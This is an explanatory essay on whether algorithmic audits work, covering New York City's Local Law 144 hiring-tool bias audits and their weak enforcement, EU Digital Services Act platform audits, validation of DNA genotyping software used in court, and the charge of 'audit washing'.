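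The other employers may not have broken the law. It applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using identical software doesn't, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. When no audit is posted, outsiders can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has nothing to report, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

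The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

One employer reported that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, since no law requires the employer to measure the bias of the people who now make the decisions.

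### Why an employer might hide its audit

Employers may have a good financial reason not to publish their audits. A year of maximum daily fines for a single violation would total $547,500, while a published audit with bad results could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

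The published results look suspiciously good. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, but auditors had said in interviews that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below it.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, made a much larger collection. They spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which contained 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This seems to contradict the earlier finding but may not, because an audit contains many ratios. The earlier reports had about 30 each. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about half of such reports would contain at least one:

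1 − (1 − 9/386)³⁰ ≈ 0.51

The same data could produce both figures, so each should be read with care. The tools sound almost free of disparities when the result is given as "nine out of 386" and much worse when it is given as "53% of audits."

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues found several reasons to doubt the ratios themselves. The most common was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and there are 40 more applicants whose sex is unknown. The reported impact ratio for women is 0.90. If all 40 were women, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere between these limits:

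45 ÷ (100 + 40) = 32%

(45 + 40) ÷ (100 + 40) = 61%

The impact ratio could therefore be as low as 0.64 or as high as 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This extreme case assumes that everyone with missing data belonged to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

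Using the median causes a different problem. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the audit reports a perfect ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of them are men, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.33, which the law doesn't require anyone to calculate.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, or use "test data" if there aren't enough real applicants. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses, so readers couldn't tell how each company's applicants had fared. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so the results couldn't show how the tool treats people.

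By definition, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one above 1. The researchers could find 2024 successors to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, even though audits are required every year.

### Enforcement, and a review of it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective".

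The State Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by making complaints themselves. Three-quarters of their calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department that enforces Local Law 144. They also rechecked 32 companies whose audits the department had examined, and found at least 17 potential problems where the department had found one. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results.

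The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But such evidence is hard to get because of null compliance, and also because the hotline loses most complaints. The department also said it lacked resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether audits are renewed each year. It declined to study why so few people complain, to search systematically for unreported violations or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

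Wright and colleagues thought the law did not let the department investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller disagreed, and the department's own check of the 32 companies suggests the Comptroller was right.

The department has since become more aggressive. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took office in January 2026, and by April Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) listed discrimination by AI among the department's interests. In November WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. Both law firms sell advice to companies worried about investigations, so they have reason to emphasise the danger. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they wrote in 2025,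 and more staff won't change employers' behaviour unless the department uses them to enforce this law.

The EEOC's vote to rescind the four-fifths rule has weakened the threat of federal action that backed the law. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that existing civil rights law is one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for automated decisions. If federal agencies stop pursuing cases over unequal outcomes, employers will have less to fear from publishing an unfavorable audit, but also less reason to fix the audited tool.

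### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids some of these problems. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission publishes a list of these services, so no company can decide for itself that it isn't covered. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include explaining how it recommends content and assessing the risks its service creates for society.

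The auditor must give one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The Commission's detailed rules also require a conclusion on each duty, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A large platform could therefore fail fairly easily. If it had 50 duties and a 97% chance of meeting each one, it would have only a 22% chance of meeting them all:

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

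The conclusions on individual duties are more informative than the overall opinion, because a platform that forgot to update one page and one that ignored a serious risk to children could both get a "negative" overall opinion.

Unlike New York's employers, the platforms must also respond to the audit's findings. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends specific measures. Within a month, the company must report how it will carry them out, or justify refusing and explain what it will do instead. It must later publish the audit and its response, though it can remove confidential information. The first of these reports appeared in late 2024.

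This gives outsiders a yearly record of faults and promises, but it's hard to tell how much the platforms have changed because of it. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, followed an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit. Regulators may still have used the audits as evidence later.

Critics say that audit requirements are vague, and they question the independence of auditors. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says that laws requiring audits, in both Europe and America, often don't make clear what auditing an AI system means. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, an auditor can easily check whether a platform published a report on time, but there's no agreed test for whether it has done enough about a risk to elections. The platform also hires and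 pays its auditor. Birhane and colleagues contrast these auditors with the "vetted researchers" who get access to data under the Act without being hired by the platform.

The third objection is that the audits may change platforms for the worse. Keller (2024), a specialist in platform law, argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* that the audits encourage companies to treat content moderation as a compliance function, built around decisions that are easy to standardise and count. A platform might then choose a simple rule that its moderators apply consistently over a better one that requires judgement. This is plausible, but showing that it has happened would require evidence from inside the companies.

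### DNA software in court

Courts can give an audit much more force than a regulator can by requesting a report. American forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if, for example, a suspect and two strangers left DNA on a shoe than if three strangers did. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, said in March 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

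A laboratory has to test the software on its own samples before using it in real cases. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) treats this test as an audit because the laboratory didn't write the software, though a laboratory that wants to use the software is hardly neutral. One aim is to find the range of samples on which the software works acceptably. A laboratory might find that it can rely on the results for mixtures of DNA from up to four people but not five.

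Judges have enforced such limits. In two federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, courts excluded the software's results because the samples were outside the range the laboratory had tested. In a third, *Lewis*, the court admitted some results and excluded others after considering similar issues. These cases are among the clearest examples of an audit changing how people use a system, because the limits came from the laboratory's own tests and the jury never saw the excluded results.

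But a court can enforce a limit only if the laboratory has set one. Jin and colleagues studied five public reports alongside ASB 018, a national standard for these tests published in 2020. They concluded that all five could be read as complying with the standard, and that all five fell short of its aims at every stage, from choosing what to examine to reporting the results:

- The standard envisages tests of the whole process, including the analyst, who has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample. The laboratories mainly tested the software.
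- It envisages limits based on the failures that the tests reveal. The laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits.
- It envisages reports that outsiders can check. The reports left out details that an outsider would need.

The researchers blame the standard's wording. It leaves important terms undefined, and laboratories can do little or no testing and still meet its requirements to "address" or "consider" various matters. Even so, in another case, *Anderson*, the court held that the software's compliance with the relevant standards, including one from the body behind ASB 018, favoured admitting the evidence.

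The study shows that a laboratory can comply with the standard without finding out where its software stops working, which is what a defendant with an unusual DNA sample most needs to know. Five reports are too few to show how common these faults are, and the study doesn't establish that the software gave a wrong answer in any real case.

### Is this audit washing?

The charge of audit washing has two parts: the audit must be weak or narrow, and somebody must get credit that it doesn't justify.

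The HireVue audit fits both parts fairly well. HireVue chose the scope, and critics accused it of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings. Some of the New York audits fit too. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

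The charge that audits falsely reassure the public doesn't fit most New York employers, though. Trained students couldn't find these employers' audits in half an hour, and an employer that wanted to look accountable would have made its audit easy to find. These employers seem to have treated the audit as a legal risk, and the public learned too little from them to be falsely reassured. The law itself may have falsely reassured some people, because early news reports said it made companies prove that their software was free of bias.

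The genotyping reports are more worrying. A judge who relies on a vague standard can give weak tests undeserved credit, and a defendant may go to prison as a result, though nobody has shown that the laboratories meant to mislead anyone. The European platform audits are harder to use for audit washing, because an auditor can publish a "negative" opinion and the company has to answer it. *Gender Shades* doesn't fit the description of audit washing, because the companies neither ordered nor controlled the audit.

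Defenders of weak audits reply that these audits at least create records and duties that others can build on. New York provides some support for this, but only because its law made employers post their audits. Researchers at Cornell and the ACLU collected the posted audits, and the department took its 32 companies from those collections. The Comptroller rechecked the department's work, and the department promised to improve. Gerchick and colleagues also used the audits to work out what a better law would require, such as a central public archive, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old reports.

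But the reply depends on other people doing a lot of work. It took volunteers, academics and a state official more than two years to get from the first posted audits to a promise of better enforcement, and the department still declined to investigate all the potential violations. A weak audit law can also make a stronger one harder to pass if lawmakers believe they have already dealt with the problem. So the argument is good when a weak audit is public and somebody has the power to act on it, but not when a company keeps the audit private or uses it to end the discussion.

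### Harm prevented

None of these studies measured how much harm audits prevented. The *Gender Shades* follow-up counted errors on a set of photographs, not wrongful arrests. Wright and colleagues say that null compliance makes it impossible to know whether New York's law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or just made it harder to monitor.

Some of the best effects of an audit law would go unrecorded. An employer might test a tool before its first official audit, find that it rejects too many older women and decide not to buy it. No audit report would exist, so a researcher who counted reports would miss this effect. Bad effects can be just as hard to see. Employers might drop a fair tool to avoid the paperwork and return to managers who are more biased. Vendors might adjust their products in ways that help the groups the audits measure but harm disabled applicants, whom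 the New York audits don't cover.

Researchers could look for these effects by repeating the résumé experiment before and after a law takes effect. If the law halved the gap in callbacks that Bertrand and Mullainathan found, from 3.2 percentage points to 1.6, researchers would need about 38,000 résumés, nearly eight times as many as the original study used, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would need roughly four times that number if they also measured a city without the law, to rule out a general change in employers' attitudes. If most employers in the city with the law didn't use automated tools, the effect would be smaller and the experiment would have to be even larger.

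It's too late to collect the "before" data in New York, though researchers could do so in the next city to pass such a law. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) instead orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. To learn whether audits help, those conducting the study would also need records of applicants who were never hired, including the ones a tool rejected before anyone read their applications.
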